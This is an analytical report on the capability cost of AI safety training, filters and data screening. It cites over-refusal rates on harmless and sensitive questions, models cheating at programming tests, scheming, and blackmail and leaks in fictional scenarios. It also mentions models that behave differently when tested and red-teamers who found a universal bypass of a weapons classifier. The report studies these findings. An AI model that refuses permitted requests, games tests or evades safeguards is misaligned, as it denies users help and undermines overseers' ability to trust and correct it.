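| Niu and colleagues, NSPO | Llama3-8B-Instruct | 43.6 | 38.9 | 43.0 |
| Niu and colleagues, NSPO | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 58.9 | 58.5 | 59.1 |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues, OGPSA | Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.3 | 43.1 | 47.9 |
| Sun, Zhang and colleagues, OGPSA | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 56.9 | 51.8 | 55.0 |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues, SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.9 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
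| Sun, Liu and colleagues, SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.5 | 61.7 | 64.8 |
| Sun, Liu and colleagues, SAVeR² | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 73.3 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

NSPO has the most impressive result. Ordinary safety training lowered Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 75.4 to 62.6, but with NSPO it was 76.4. On HarmBench, NSPO cut harmful answers from 7.5 to 0.2 per cent, compared with 5.7 per cent after ordinary training. The mathematics examples used to protect the model came from the same source as GSM8K, which may have helped, but the MMLU score also held up, at 63.6. The exception was AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model responds to instructions, where the score fell by 2.9 points, slightly more than with ordinary training.

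OGPSA recovered most of the loss, but its headline figure is misleading. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that it increased Qwen's "average gain", the average percentage change across ten tests of safety and general skills, from 34.0 to 42.7 per cent. About 86 per cent of that increase comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on which the original model scored 3.3. Ordinary training reduced that score to 0.5 and OGPSA kept it at 3.0, which is a large difference in percentage terms but only 2.5 points. The result on IFEval is stronger evidence, because Qwen's score fell from 64.3 to 51.9 with ordinary training but only to 64.0 with OGPSA. On MMLU, however, OGPSA did worse than ordinary training, lowering the score from 73.5 to 70.6 rather than 72.1.

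The SAVeR² paper claims to have effectively eliminated the performance loss. That claim is too strong, because the paper's 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8 to 33.7 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The mathematical guarantee also covers only the first-order (linear) effect of each training step, and the effects it leaves out can build up over many steps.

The gains at 1.5 and 14 billion parameters don't show that safety training made the models more capable either. Sun, Liu and colleagues trained on mathematics and code at the same time as safety, and the mathematics and code training alone could have raised the scores. Their mathematical analysis compares each training step with one that trains only on reasoning, which is the right baseline for opportunity cost. But the table compares the finished model's scores with those of the starting model, which is an easier standard to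 meet.

Preventing safety training from reducing a model's performance can take extra computing. In one comparison by Sun, Zhang and colleagues, ordinary safety training took 109 minutes, training with OGPSA took 176, and the older remedy of mixing in general training examples took 245. NSPO added only about 5 per cent to the time of each training step on Llama, and was faster than GRPO with its usual penalty for drift.

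### Real conflict or crude training

Much of the loss on general tests seems to come from crude training. Niu and colleagues trained another copy of Llama on the same collection of answers, but taught it to prefer the more helpful answer instead of the safer one. Its GSM8K score fell from 75.4 to 60.0, a larger drop than safety training had caused. The model also became far more dangerous, giving harmful answers to 57 per cent of HarmBench requests. Because training on the same data lowered the score even when safety wasn't the aim, testing only the safety-trained copy can't show that safety caused the loss.

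The protective methods greatly reduced harmful answers without lowering the mathematics score, which is further evidence that mathematical ability and safety do not conflict strongly.

But NSPO still involves a trade-off. When Niu and colleagues increased the number of general examples from 500 to 2,000, the model kept more of its general skills but became less safe. Protecting more skills leaves fewer directions in which safety training can change the model.

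A developer also has to know which skills to protect. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues protected only helpfulness in Qwen, its score on SimpleQA, a test of factual accuracy, fell from 3.3 to 1.9. When they protected only truthfulness, its SimpleQA score was 3.2, but its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 64.3 to 61.7. A developer could easily damage a skill it neither protected nor tested.

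### Refusals of harmless and sensitive questions

Safety and capability are more likely to conflict over requests that sound dangerous but are harmless, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process. Sun, Liu and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter model on such requests. It refused 4.7 per cent of them before safety training and 47.7 per cent after SAVeR² training. When the researchers added harmless requests to the training, the refusal rate fell to 22.3 per cent, but the average safety score also fell, from 99.0 to 96.1.

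The model that lost only 0.7 points on general tests has the same safety scores as the version that refused almost half of these harmless requests, so they appear to be the same model. If so, the 0.7-point drop understates the loss for users who ask innocent questions about sensitive subjects.

SAVeR² with the added examples did better on both measures than STAR-1, which led the model to refuse 35 per cent of the harmless requests and gave it a safety score of 94.3. SafeChain brought refusals down to 2 per cent, but its safety score of 59.3 was only slightly above the original model's 51.7. Better training can clearly reduce the conflict here, though none of these methods came close to removing it.

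Refusals also depend on the subject. *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on survey questions about values in 16 countries of the Middle East and North Africa. Instruction-trained models refused 23.9 per cent of questions on sensitive subjects, such as gay rights and domestic violence, and 12.4 per cent of benign ones. Only 29 questions were sensitive, so these figures may not hold for other subjects or regions.

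Refusals increased with each stage of training. OLMo-32B, an open model, refused 9.3 per cent of the sensitive questions after it had learned to imitate example answers, 18.6 per cent after DPO, and 35.7 per cent after a final stage of reinforcement learning. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer didn't fall, which suggests that the later stages made it refuse more often without erasing its knowledge.

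Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities that models assigned to each possible answer at the moment they refused, and scored these against real survey results, with 1 as a perfect match. Refused answers scored 0.718, and answers that the models gave freely scored 0.690. The difference is small, and on average it didn't appear in the extra questions when the set was widened to 222. But when the researchers removed the internal direction that triggers refusals, the models gave the answers they had been withholding, so this kind of loss is easier to reverse than forgotten mathematics.

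Developers may have intended some of these refusals. A developer may not want its model to state what people in a given country think about homosexuality, even if the model's answer would match the survey. In that case the person who asked doesn't get an answer, but the model is behaving as the developer wanted.

### Unequal losses across languages

A developer that tests only in English can miss losses in other languages. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared English with Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai on four open models with 27 to 72 billion parameters. They made a copy of each model without the internal direction that triggers refusals, a change that leaves most other skills intact. They gave both versions harmless requests that sound dangerous and had another model, GPT-5-mini, judge which answer was more helpful.

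They define the cost of safety in a language as the share of comparisons that the unrestricted copy wins. The extra cost for speakers of a language L is

extra cost = cost in L − cost in English

Both versions of the model answer in the same language, so this design separates the effect of safety training from the weaknesses many models already have in some languages.

Safety training generally reduced performance more in other languages than it did in English. The gaps were larger for Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, although their developers emphasise support for many languages, and smaller for Llama 3.3. In many cases, speakers of other languages also got less protection from harmful answers than English speakers did. Chinese speakers got nearly the same protection as English speakers, but most models still lost more performance in Chinese.

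A small loss of performance didn't always mean that safety training had worked well. In some languages, Qwen3 seemed to lose very little performance, but its safety training was also less effective. Its answers remained helpful partly because it failed to detect requests it should have refused.

Refusals explained most of the gap on the hardest set of requests. On the other two sets, the model with safety training refused hardly more often than the unrestricted copy, but its answers were less helpful. When both versions answered, the AI judge mostly based its preferences on how usable and complete the information was. A developer that counts only refusals would miss this loss of helpfulness. The result relies on the AI judge and on machine-translated questions, and the unrestricted copy only approximates a model that never had safety training.

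### Whether larger models lose less

Most before-and-after experiments use models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, far smaller and weaker than the best commercial systems of 2026. The largest exception is the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters. After Sun, Liu and colleagues trained it with SAVeR², its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3, while the share of harmful requests for which its written reasoning correctly identified the danger rose from 38 to 73 per cent. This is encouraging, but one test of knowledge cannot show how the training affected the model's mathematics or programming.

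Among small models, size has no obvious effect on how much performance a model loses to safety training. Sun, Zhang and colleagues gave ordinary safety training to Qwen models of three sizes. IFEval scores fell by 5.4 points for the model with 0.5 billion parameters, 3.3 for the one with 3 billion and 7.0 for the one with 7 billion. Zahraei and colleagues likewise found no clear link between a model's size and how much more often it refused sensitive questions than benign ones. The correlation across 17 models was 0.17, which could easily be chance. GPT-5 gave the most accurate answers to sensitive questions and refused them hardly more often than benign ones, so a model can do well on both measures. Its size may not be the only reason, since its developer may also have trained it differently.

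The lesson about crude training probably applies to larger models, because they also use the same parameters for many tasks. The exact scores will probably differ, because commercial developers can afford more varied training data than a university team and can test for damage and correct it before release. They may also train for safety and usefulness together, in which case there is no finished model without safety training and even the developer has no baseline score.

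## Safety work that makes systems more capable

Developers often train models for safety and usefulness together because some methods improve both. *The case for a negative alignment tax*, by staff at the technology company AE Studio, argues that researchers should look for more methods like this. AE Studio reasons as follows:

1. Companies will keep building more powerful AI, because the commercial rewards are so large.
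2. They are more likely to adopt a safety technique if it also makes their systems more capable.
3. At least one technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), already does this.
4. Researchers can probably find others that do it better.

If all this is right, a technique that improves both safety and capability is worth more than one that improves safety equally but doesn't change capability. In the best case, no company could compete without it. AE Studio concedes that no robust technique like this exists yet, that RLHF probably won't work for much more advanced systems, and that some trade-offs would remain. The candidates it favours, such as AI that considers other people's interests in everything it does, are speculative.

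AE Studio also surveyed over 100 alignment researchers who work on grants. About 70 per cent disagreed that researchers should avoid alignment work with "some probability" of advancing capabilities, and about 65 per cent disagreed that the two goals are mutually exclusive. The respondents had expected their colleagues to be more hostile to capability work than they were. But both statements are extreme, and someone who opposes most research that speeds up AI could still reject a ban on all work with any chance of doing so. The survey therefore shows that few of these researchers hold an absolute view, but it is weak evidence of how often safety work improves capabilities enough to offset its drawbacks.

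### Whether RLHF made safety free

Researchers developed RLHF partly to make AI follow human wishes, and companies adopted it because people preferred the models it produced. *The case for a negative alignment tax* compares GPT-4 before and after this kind of training and finds the trained version both safer and far more useful. It also quotes a 2022 Anthropic paper, which reported that such training improved large models and made only those with fewer than about 10 billion parameters less capable.

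This comparison combines two changes, because the training taught GPT-4 both to answer questions and to refuse dangerous ones. Suppose, hypothetically, that the original model scores 20 for usefulness, a version trained only to be helpful scores 80, and a version trained to be helpful and harmless scores 76. The full training raised the score by 56 points, but its safety part lowered it by 4. A commenter on AE Studio's post expected real scores to follow the same pattern, saying that the model would probably be more capable if raters rewarded only helpfulness, and that many users already complain about refusals.

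The commenter argued more broadly that even when a technique improves both capability and safety, using it for safety can take extra work or time. For example, a developer can have an AI agent check whether each action will work and what resources it will use before taking it. Adding a check for ethical problems requires almost no new software, but makes each decision slightly slower. The commenter acknowledged that RLHF might take less work to set up with safety included than without it, because people who compare answers tend to consider both capability and safety unless told not to.

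AE Studio replied that some techniques can serve either safety or capability, while others inherently improve both, and it put RLHF in the second group. Both sides have a point, because they are addressing different questions. Safety research helped to produce a method that made AI much more useful, so the research may well have added at least as much capability as it took away. But every major developer now has the method, and its history doesn't show how much capability a company would lose by training a model for harmlessness as well as helpfulness.

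AE Studio's other main example is o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2024. It was better than earlier models at solving hard problems and at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. AE Studio attributes this to rewarding each step of the model's reasoning. OpenAI didn't say in its public documentation whether it had done so, which makes the example weak.

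### Training on beneficial traits

A better experiment changes only the safety part of the training. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They gave two copies of a model the same amount of reinforcement learning. One copy trained only on OpenAI's standard data. For the other, they replaced 5 per cent of that data with invented conversations in which they rewarded the model for 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about harm.

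In one conversation, a manager wants brighter lights on 620 warehouse robots before an important visit in 50 minutes, and the change requires a software update. A good answer looks for a way to avoid the update, or limits it to a few robots that are charging and prepares a way to reverse it.

The copy trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and benefit to users, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all of them. Thirty of the gains were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. It also matched or beat the other copy on all four tests of general skills.

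| Test | Standard training (%) | With beneficial traits (%) | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5 | 76.2 | +4.7 (2.2 to 7.1) |
| HMMT (competition mathematics) | 66.2 | 71.0 | +4.8 (−1.1 to 10.7) |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 23.4 | 30.5 | +7.1 (4.8 to 9.4) |
| Instruction following | 16.4 | 17.6 | +1.2 (−3.5 to 5.9) |

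The science and software gains look like a negative alignment tax, but Jagadeesh and colleagues claim only that they found no loss of capability. That caution is sensible because the intervals reflect only variation between test questions. Two training runs can also differ by luck, and the paper reports no repeat runs. The new data also covered more than safety. The 15 traits include "dense usefulness", which means packing practical value into a short answer, and the conversations covered mathematics, science and engineering.

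The safety gains are better supported, because the researchers also trained a copy on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness instead of the traits. That copy didn't improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while rewarding the traits improved scores on seven. Another copy, whose 5 per cent contained only health conversations, still improved on 17 of 19 tests on other subjects. Its score on a test of whether models cheat at programming tasks they can't solve honestly rose from 13.6 to 40.0 per cent, where a higher score means less cheating.

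The training did make the model refuse more often. Refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5 to 2.7 per cent, which would mean 12,000 more per million conversations. They rose from 13.2 to 23.9 per cent on the safety tests, where refusing is sometimes the right response.

Jagadeesh and colleagues checked whether refusals explained the safety gains by comparing the two copies only on questions that both answered. The copy trained on the traits still did better on 19 of 20 tests, by an average of 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. But seven of those tests measure the trained traits directly, and without them the average gain is 0.06. On a test of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its instructions, the gain almost disappears, with the score rising only from 0.549 to 0.551. More frequent refusals therefore probably explain much of the improvement on that test.

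The gains were also smaller on more realistic tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests drew on conversations with real users, and the average gain on these was 3.6 points. The average for the other 37 works out to about 11.5 points. The smaller figure is probably a better guide to what customers would notice.

### Alignment pretraining

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tried to make models safer earlier, during their first training on huge amounts of text. Much writing about AI describes it deceiving or harming people, and the researchers suspected that models learn to behave like the AI in this text. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some of these, about 1 per cent of the text was synthetic documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts safely.

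They then asked each model to choose between a safe and a harmful action in thousands of short scenarios. The extra documents cut harmful choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Many of the documents described situations similar to those in the questions, so a fairer test is a separate set of questions drawn from textbooks, which had no matching documents. On those questions, harmful choices fell from 40 to 6 per cent.

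The effect also persisted after later training. When both models had received the same helpfulness and safety training and were instructed to behave well, the ordinary model chose the harmful action 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the model trained on the extra documents.

Tice and colleagues describe the effect on general capability as marginal. The average score on seven tests fell from 49 to 45 per cent, a relative drop of about 8 per cent. The largest falls were 11 points each, on ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, and PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. On PIQA, the score fell from 66 to 55 per cent. Guessing would score 50 per cent because each question has two answer options, so the model lost most of its advantage over guessing.

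Adding the documents only near the end of this stage reduced the average capability loss to about 2 points and kept most of the safety gain. Each model took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, which was too much for the researchers to repeat the runs, so some of the loss may be chance. The loss looks small for the safety gained, but the average capability score didn't rise in any version, so this is still a small net loss in capability.

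### Safety tests that track capability

A model that becomes more capable may also score higher on safety tests without any safety work. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) use the title term to mean presenting a capability gain as progress on safety. They measured how closely safety scores follow capability to find out which tests make this easy.

Researchers collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability tests and put every test on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that differed most between models. This combination accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation and gave each model a single capability score.

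Next, Ren and colleagues ranked the models by capability and by safety and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are exactly reversed, and about 0 if they are unrelated. They scored every safety test so that a higher score means a safer model. For comparison, pairs of capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68.

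| Safety test | What it measures | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving the answers people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people write to get around refusals | −0.31 |
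| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the tests correlated closely with capability. MT-Bench is relevant to the argument about RLHF because it measures what RLHF trains for. A developer could get a higher MT-Bench score just by training a larger model.

Some tests track capability because of how they are scored. Suppose one model is 60 per cent confident in every answer and right 60 per cent of the time, while another is 90 per cent confident and right 90 per cent of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, meaning that their confidence matches their accuracy. The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and the result, and lower is better. The first model scores 0.24 and the second 0.09, so the second appears better calibrated although it is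 only more accurate. Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and better Brier scores, but only 0.20 when they measured the gap between confidence and accuracy directly.

Google DeepMind used BBQ, a test of social bias, in a way its designers hadn't intended. BBQ includes questions with a clear correct answer as a check on its ambiguous ones. Google DeepMind reported scores on these clear questions as a measure of safety, although they have a correlation of 0.77 with capability. Public relations is one motive for presenting capability results as safety results. Researchers may also describe ordinary capability work as safety work to win grants.

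A safety gain can be real even when safety scores correlate highly with capability. A model that repeats fewer medical myths is safer for its users, whatever caused the improvement. But a developer that would have made the model more capable anyway can't credit the gain to safety work. Ren and colleagues conclude that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that greater capability won't solve. Correlations across models can also mislead, because newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. The two scores could rise together even if capability didn't improve safety.

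The negative correlations show why greater capability can't replace safety work. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, because GPT-2 couldn't have helped anyone design a weapon.

Later research on AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, is less conclusive. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models in *Safety, or Just Capability?*. One of the tests, R-Judge, asks a model whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The correlation between R-Judge accuracy and MMLU scores was 0.71 when they counted both safe and unsafe records, but only 0.16 when they counted safe records alone. With their first nine models, the correlation for safe records alone had been 0.85.

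The same team first found an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the correlation across 18 models was 0.02. Even the figures from 26 older models in *Safetywashing* may therefore not hold for today's systems. Wang and colleagues also found that models with more knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes preliminary evidence from several other tests that more capable agents misbehave more or are easier to attack.

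In a related check for OpenAI's study of beneficial traits, Jagadeesh and colleagues measured how scores on 33 alignment tests correlated across 13 of the company's models. The average correlation was 0.107, and it fell to 0.063 after they removed the part that capability could explain. Capability therefore seems to account for some, but not all, of what these tests have in common.

### The dispute over spillovers

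Some researchers also worry about work that really does improve both safety and capability. RLHF made models easier to sell, and those sales help fund larger models. If greater capability brings new dangers, safety work that increases capability could leave the world less safe. AE Studio argues that companies will pursue capability anyway, so it is better for them to use techniques that also make their systems safer.

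A simple example shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose each extra point of capability means that a developer needs k more points of safety. Technique A adds 6 points of safety and 4 of capability, so its net benefit to each company that uses it is

6 − 4k

All ten companies in an industry adopt technique A because it improves their products, but only three adopt technique B, which adds 6 points of safety and no capability.

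| Safety needed per point of capability (k) | Total benefit of A | Total benefit of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40 | 18 |
| 1 | 20 | 18 |
| 2 | −20 | 18 |

A is better if k is below 1.05, but it does harm wherever companies use it if k is above 1.5. If the companies would soon have gained the same 4 points of capability some other way, A does less harm than the table shows. If a single careless company could cause a disaster, getting all ten to adopt a technique matters more than the total benefit, as long as k is below 1.5. Nobody has measured k, and it probably differs between skills, because better hacking creates many more new dangers than better arithmetic does.

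Another commenter on *The case for a negative alignment tax* pointed out that alignment work could make AI more useful on average while the easiest way to build extremely powerful AI remained unsafe. A company could then have a negative alignment tax for years and still face a large positive one on the system that matters most. AE Studio accepted this and said it didn't welcome every capability gain from alignment research. It values techniques that inherently improve both alignment and capability, because companies seeking the most capable AI would have a reason to choose them over methods that improve only capability.

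The case for safety work that also makes systems more capable is strongest for techniques that improve reliability or honesty without adding much dangerous skill. If a technique makes a model better at everything, AE Studio's argument holds only if companies were about to reach the same capability anyway.

### A test for joint gains

When a developer says that a technique made its model both safer and more capable, an outsider can check the claim with two comparisons:

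safety gain = safety with the technique − safety of an equally capable model without it

capability gain = capability with the technique − capability from the best other use of the same resources

A joint gain requires an improvement in both capability and safety. Suppose a technique raises a model's capability from 50 to 55 and its safety from 60 to 70. To separate the technique's effect on safety from the effect of higher capability, the developer trains a copy of the original model by ordinary means until its capability also reaches 55. If the copy scores 68 for safety, the technique accounts for only 2 of the 10 points, and the other 8 come from the increase in capability. If the copy's safety fell to 58, the technique would account for 12 points.

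The developer should train several copies of each kind, so that the result doesn't depend on one lucky run. It should also count refusals of harmless requests, and test dangerous skills separately from useful ones. The safety tests need to resemble ordinary use because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

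OpenAI's study comes closest to meeting this standard. Its two main copies used equal computing power, and rewarding helpfulness on the same conversations didn't reproduce the safety gains. But people also had to design the traits and the conversations, so equal computing power didn't mean equal resources. The standard data may also not have been the best alternative use of the 5 per cent. To establish a negative alignment tax, OpenAI would need to repeat the training runs and compare the model with one developed with the same effort, using the best capability training OpenAI knows.

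## What filters and screened training data cost

A developer can make a model safer without changing it by running a second program that checks its conversations and stops the dangerous ones. The model keeps all its skills, but the filter adds inference overhead, which is the extra computation a safeguard needs for each answer, as a share of what the answer itself needs. It also causes over-refusal, because any filter blocks some harmless requests. Anthropic has published figures on both for two generations of a filter that screens for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

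### The first version

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, built their filters from language models. They wrote a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they call a constitution. It permits explaining the properties of household chemicals, for example, and forbids acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote many examples of both kinds, and the team trained two filters on them. One checks each request, while the other checks the answer as the protected model writes it and can stop it partway.

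The team made an early prototype very strict, and it refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which was too much for any company to sell. The team then listed many more harmless subjects, adjusted the threshold for blocking, and built the filters from a smaller model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. With the same list of forbidden subjects, refusals fell to about 1.7 per cent, and fewer of the attacks collected during the first round of testing succeeded. The testers hadn't aimed those attacks at the new version, so the comparison may make it look more secure than it is. Even so, this level of protection clearly didn't require refusing anywhere near 44 per cent of traffic.

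The best-known figures come from a narrower version of the filter that screened only for chemical weapons. It cut the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86 per cent to under 5 per cent. It also increased inference compute by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations tested.

Sharma and colleagues estimated the overhead from Anthropic's public prices, and nearly all of it was the cost of having the filters read text. In a sample of 1,000 exchanges, the average input had about 19,300 tokens (words or parts of words) and the average answer about 600. The filters had to read both, so about 97 per cent of what they read was input that the model had already processed.

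### A cheap check on everything and a costly one on a few

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, avoided most of this second reading. A model's internal states carry information about whether a conversation is harmful. A probe is a simple formula that turns them into a score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

Here the x's are the numbers in the model's internal states, and the w's and b are numbers learned from examples of harmful and harmless exchanges. The model already computes its internal states, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, would need about 377,000 operations per token. A separate filter with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

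The probe scores all traffic and passes about 5.5 per cent of it to a larger filter built from Claude Haiku 4.5, which reads the request and the answer together. For these exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × filter score

The system refuses if the final score is too high. Out of 10,000 exchanges, about 550 go to the larger filter and 5 end in a refusal. Anthropic can make the probe very sensitive because it can raise hundreds of false alarms without causing a refusal.

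The team developed this design in steps and had red-teamers, people who try to break a system's safeguards, test each version. They considered a weakness serious if an attack drew detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

| System | Computation (earlier system = 100) | Red-team queries | Serious weaknesses found | Weaknesses per thousand queries | Share of live traffic refused (%) |
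|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 0.073 |
| One filter that reads request and answer together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 0.038 |
| Small filter, then larger filter | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 0.036 |
| Probe, then larger filter | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 0.050 |

The 3.5 per cent is a share of the earlier safeguard's computation, and people can easily mistake it for a share of the model's. If the earlier safeguard added 23.7 per cent to the cost of inference, the new one adds

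0.035 × 23.7% ≈ 0.8%

This arithmetic is rough because the "earlier system" may not be the same in the two papers. The system behind the 23.7 per cent figure looked only for chemical weapons, used Claude 3.5 Haiku for both filters and guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The system in the table covered all four kinds of weapon, used a smaller model for one of its filters and guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7.

The result is still close to the company's own figure. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the overhead at roughly 1 per cent on the traffic of Claude Opus 4, one of its larger models. A filter of a given size adds proportionally more overhead to a smaller model, so the figure is probably higher for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model Cunningham and colleagues designed the final system to guard.

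The rate of serious weaknesses fell by 73 per cent, but the final figure rests on a single weakness. At the earlier system's rate, red-teamers would have found 3.7 on average in the same number of queries, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The later tests were probably harder to pass, however, since Anthropic had raised the top reward to $35,000 and given red-teamers practice questions. Protection probably did improve, but red-teaming can miss weaknesses. With substantial effort, experts outside the reward programme found a universal way past the version with a small and a larger filter.

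### Who gets refused

The table supports a cut in refusals of about a third. Cunningham and colleagues' own copy of the earlier system refused 0.073 per cent of live traffic, compared with 0.050 per cent for the new system. Anthropic describes a larger drop of 87 per cent, from 0.38 to 0.05 per cent. The last step raised refusals from 0.036 to 0.050 per cent while cutting computation to an eighth. These rates come from different periods and different models, and they include any requests that deserved refusal, so small differences between them mean little.

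At 0.05 per cent, the filter refuses 500 requests in every million. These refusals are unlikely to be spread evenly across users. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters' extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than separate filters did. If 1 per cent of requests came from chemists and biologists, and all the filter's mistakes fell on them, it would refuse one in twenty of their requests.

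The overhead is also low because few customers ever say anything that sounds like weapons work, so the larger filter, which accounts for nearly all of the system's computation, rarely runs. If half of all traffic looked suspicious enough to need the larger filter, as might happen with a hacking filter on a service for programmers, the overhead would be about nine times as high. The 1 per cent figure is therefore good evidence about weapons filters but weak evidence about filters in general.

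### Recovered waste or new knowledge

The first version of Anthropic's filter wasted only the computation that Anthropic could have avoided in January 2025, with the knowledge and models it had then. That a later version used far less computation and was no less safe does not by itself mean that the first version wasted most of its computation.

The first step in the table was an ordinary purchase of safety, with half as much computation again for about half the rate of serious weaknesses. The savings came afterwards, when computation fell from 150 to 3.5, or about 43-fold. Cunningham and colleagues report enough detail to split this into three factors:

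43 ≈ 3 × 1.8 × 8

The 3 came from a newer filter model and more efficient software around it. The 1.8, the rest of the savings from the two-filter version, came from checking everything with a small filter first. The 8 came from replacing that small filter with the probe.

The 1.8 seems to come from eliminating waste. Anthropic could probably have started with a two-stage filter, since running a check that takes little compute before one that takes more is an old idea, and OpenAI used such a filter in 2025.

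The 8 came mostly from research. Researchers have used simple probes since at least 2016, and Sharma and colleagues mentioned them as an option. But a plain probe let through more attacks than any other version in the team's comparison of training methods. It became good enough only after the team averaged its scores over 16 tokens at a time and changed the training to give the most suspicious passages the most weight. This new knowledge pushes the production frontier outward.

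The figure of 3 combines the effects of more efficient software and a newer filter model, which the paper doesn't separate. The software gains may come from removing earlier waste. The newer filter model came out of Anthropic's capability work, so its contribution is a spillover from capability to safety.

One way to add up these savings is to count how many times the cost halved. A 43-fold fall is about 5.4 halvings, of which the small filter accounts for 0.8 and the newer model and software for another 1.6. Recovered waste therefore explains about a sixth of the fall if only the small filter is counted, and a little under half if the whole threefold saving from the newer model and software is included. The split would be somewhat different if the team had made the improvements in another order, but research and better models probably explain more of the fall than recovered waste does.

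The research itself also took labor and money. The 2026 paper has 29 authors, all at Anthropic, and red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version alone. The 2025 prototype took roughly 4,700 hours of red-teaming and $95,000 in rewards. Neither paper reports how much was spent on salaries or on training the filters, so outsiders cannot work out the total cost.

The savings may well have repaid the cost of the research. If a company spends $1 billion a year on answering its customers, cutting the overhead from 23.7 to 1 per cent saves it $227 million a year, which would pay for a very large research team. A company that spends $1 million saves $227,000, which might pay for one researcher. Small developers therefore have much less reason to do this research themselves, although they can now copy a published design.

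### Removing dangerous text before training

A filter on conversations works only while the developer runs the model, because anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the filter. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to make open models safer by removing text about dangerous biology from the training data, so that the models would never learn it.

Screening the training data also involved a check that needed little computation, followed by one that needed more. A program searched each document for listed terms and passed about 92 per cent of documents without further review. A small language model then judged the rest. This second check needed 0.83 per cent as much computation as training the model, and the whole process took about a day and a half on 80 advanced chips. The developer screens the data once per training run, whereas a conversation filter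 uses computation with every answer.

Filtering's share of training computation should also fall as models grow. Training computation rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, while the work of checking a given body of text stays the same. O'Brien and colleagues' models had 6.9 billion parameters. For a model ten times as large, trained on the same text, the same check would take about 0.08 per cent of the training computation.

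O'Brien and colleagues found that models trained on filtered data scored close to chance on questions about dangerous biology. The models' scores stayed low even after further training on 300 million tokens of text on the subject, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards could withstand. The researchers found no loss of performance on unrelated tests.

Using the word list alone throughout training slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, according to *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the research group that led the project. The word list flagged 9.4 per cent of documents in the last stage of training, and the small language model used as a second check cleared nearly half of these. A developer that skips the second check saves less than 1 per cent of its computation but discards a lot of harmless science.

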